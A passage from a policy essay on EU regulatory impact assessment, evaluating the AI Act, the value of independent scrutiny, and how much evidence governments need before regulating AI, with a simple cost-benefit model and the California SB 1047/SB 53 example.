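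Timing matters as much as content. The Commission kept its publication deadline of three months after the proposal, and the Ombudsman asked it to reconsider. The Commission could instead promise to publish before the Parliament's committee votes, so that laws that move faster would have earlier deadlines.

The Commission argues for flexibility because a full assessment takes more than a year on average, which is a real problem when a deadline is near. Its other argument is much weaker. It told the Ombudsman that legislators had adopted or nearly finished negotiating all the disputed proposals, and that this showed they considered the evidence sufficient. But legislators also pass laws in response to political pressure, such as farmers blocking roads, so passing a law doesn't show that they found the evidence sufficient.

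The reform could improve in one respect on what happened with AI. If the Commission had treated the omnibus as a "targeted" proposal under the new approach, the Board would have read the analysis and made recommendations, but in fact it saw nothing. The Commission says the changes will lead to more impact assessments. Outsiders can check this against figures from the Council of the European Union, which show that an average of 48 per cent of legislative proposals had an impact assessment between 2014 and 2024, and only 15 per cent in 2024.

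Critics from different camps doubt that the reform will help. Saravakos (2026), writing for a network of free-market think tanks, argues in *Speed Over Substance* that the EU's main problem is the poor quality of its laws and assessments, which faster procedures won't fix. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026) supports simpler rules but asks for stronger evidence and clearer safeguards. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the Commission was still revising the detailed rules in October 2026. The wording of those rules matters more than that of the Communication because officials work from the rules.

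### Data collection and review dates in the law

The Commission's first full evaluation of the AI Act is due by August 2029. Under the original timetable, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment would have applied for three years by then. After the postponement, they will have applied for 20 months, and the rules for AI in regulated products for only 12. Officials also need time to collect and analyse data, so they may have data from only the first few months of compliance, when firms still have one-off costs and authorities have handled few cases.

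A good evaluation also needs figures from before the rules apply. One of the largest gaps in the 2021 cost estimate is the share of providers that already have a quality management system, which nobody will be able to observe properly after December 2027. With about 7,425 providers, a random sample of roughly 365 would give the share to within five percentage points. If each spent two hours answering, at €40 an hour, the survey would cost firms only about €29,000 in total. A random sample would be hard to get, because no complete list of providers exists yet and badly prepared firms may not reply.

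Setting a date for a review is often not enough to make it happen. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026), departments were failing to evaluate more than 40 per cent of regulations as planned before the Committee began publishing data on evaluations. The Committee credits publication with a huge fall in missed evaluations. It is describing its own success, and other pressures may have helped, but a public list of overdue reviews costs so little that the case for one doesn't need strong evidence.

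A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The European Commission plans to use such clauses "where appropriate". They give legislators a strong reason to ask for an evaluation. But the public could lose the law's protection if negotiations over renewal stall, and firms may delay investing in compliance if they expect the law to lapse.

### Whether scrutiny improves the analysis

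The Regulatory Policy Committee argues for scrutiny by comparing the first and final versions of UK impact assessments, many of which pass only after revision. In the EU, the assessments for the AI Act and the cloud law also passed only after being rejected.

This shows that officials can respond to a list of faults. But the Board both lists the faults and scores the response, so a higher score may reflect only better writing. Officials can explain an assumption more clearly, admit a gap or add a paragraph on small firms without changing any estimates. In the cloud file, they answered one of the Board's last requests by adding one sentence.

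The Committee asks what the quality of analysis would be without its scrutiny, and nobody knows. Departments might write worse first drafts if no one were going to read them, and then the comparison would understate the effect of scrutiny. But they might also submit unfinished work because they expect the Committee to find the faults, and then the comparison would overstate it. The Committee's grades for cost-benefit analysis fell between 2022 and 2024 while scrutiny continued, so scrutiny isn't enough to prevent a decline.

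The changes to the cloud law are better evidence than any score, because officials redefined sovereignty and added costs they had left out. The Regulatory Policy Committee describes a similar change in trade agreements, where early drafts stressed opportunities and final versions also covered costs and risks. But both are selected cases. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, wrote in 2024 that the EU's Board has a good reputation for holding the Commission to account, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

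Most independent research is American. In 2016, Jerry Ellig and Rosemarie Fike compared the quality scores of US regulatory analyses with the procedures behind them. Their results suggest that quality would improve if OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, had a larger role. But this is a correlation, and OIRA may spend more time on rules that agencies have also worked harder on. In a 2012 study, Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall found little connection between how much information an analysis contained and the net benefits of the rule. If that holds more widely, adding information to an analysis won't necessarily improve the policy.

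In a fairer test, independent readers would assess the first and final drafts without knowing which was which. Better still, researchers could check whether scrutinised forecasts are more accurate. Suppose half of unscrutinised forecasts fall within 25 per cent of the cost measured later, and scrutiny raises that share to 70 per cent. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 90 properly evaluated laws in each group. No single country is likely to have that many evaluated laws soon.

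### How much evidence to demand before acting

Better assessments help only if somebody decides how good the evidence has to be. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn against setting the standard too high. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence on AI is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are easier to measure than others, and risks without precedent leave no record. A high standard therefore excludes certain kinds of risk, however serious they are.

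The history of tobacco shows that companies can abuse the demand for evidence, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence on AI is. By the mid-1960s, researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in many large studies, and no comparable evidence exists for the most extreme AI risks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for them, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want policy both to draw on evidence and to generate it through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models.

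The case against regulating early is that early rules are expensive and tend to stay. David Collingridge described a dilemma in 1980 in which a new technology's effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Opponents of early regulation argue that laws, too, are hard to change by the time their effects are clear. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. They did not put a value on the privacy that users gained, so their estimate shows a harm but not whether it outweighed the benefit. Still, a lawmaker who expected the GDPR's main burden to be paperwork would not have foreseen the loss of apps.

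The AI literacy duty is a smaller example. It applied from February 2025, without any assessment, until legislators softened it in July 2026. If the Commission's figure of €1,000 per firm is right, firms had spent about €330 million on it by then. How hard a rule is to undo depends a lot on who made it, though. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule only four months after the Commerce Department had issued it.

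A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a government can impose a rule now, or wait a year and then know whether it works. Acting now is better if

p × H > C + (1 − p) × R

Here p is the probability that the rule works, H is the harm it would then prevent that year, C is its cost that year, and R is the cost of undoing it if it fails. For example, a rule might cost €200 million and prevent €600 million of harm if it works. If the government can repeal it for free, a 33 per cent chance that it works is enough. If undoing it costs €300 million, the chance has to be above 56 per cent, and if undoing it costs €1.2 billion, above 78 per cent.

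Opponents of early rules mostly believe that R is large. Casper and colleagues would dispute that a year of waiting brings knowledge. If the evidence is inside companies that have no duty to share it, the government will face the same choice next year with the same p, after a year without protection. If the harm is irreversible, H can be large enough to justify acting on a low probability.

Rules that generate evidence do well in this model because they usually impose little burden, are easy to repeal, and shorten the wait for evidence. They still take some work to comply with, as the complaints about documentation under the AI Act show, and that work is wasted if nobody reads the results.

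California has tried something close to this approach. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with strict safety duties for developers of the largest models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He asked experts for a report, which recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which does much of this but omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The new law should help the state learn whether it needs a stricter one, though the year without a catastrophe doesn't prove that waiting was safe.

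The same standard should apply when governments loosen rules. A mistaken delay or repeal also harms people, and they are rarely the ones whose savings officials have calculated. Two of the three proposals in the Ombudsman's cases, on sustainability and on farming, relaxed existing duties without an impact assessment.
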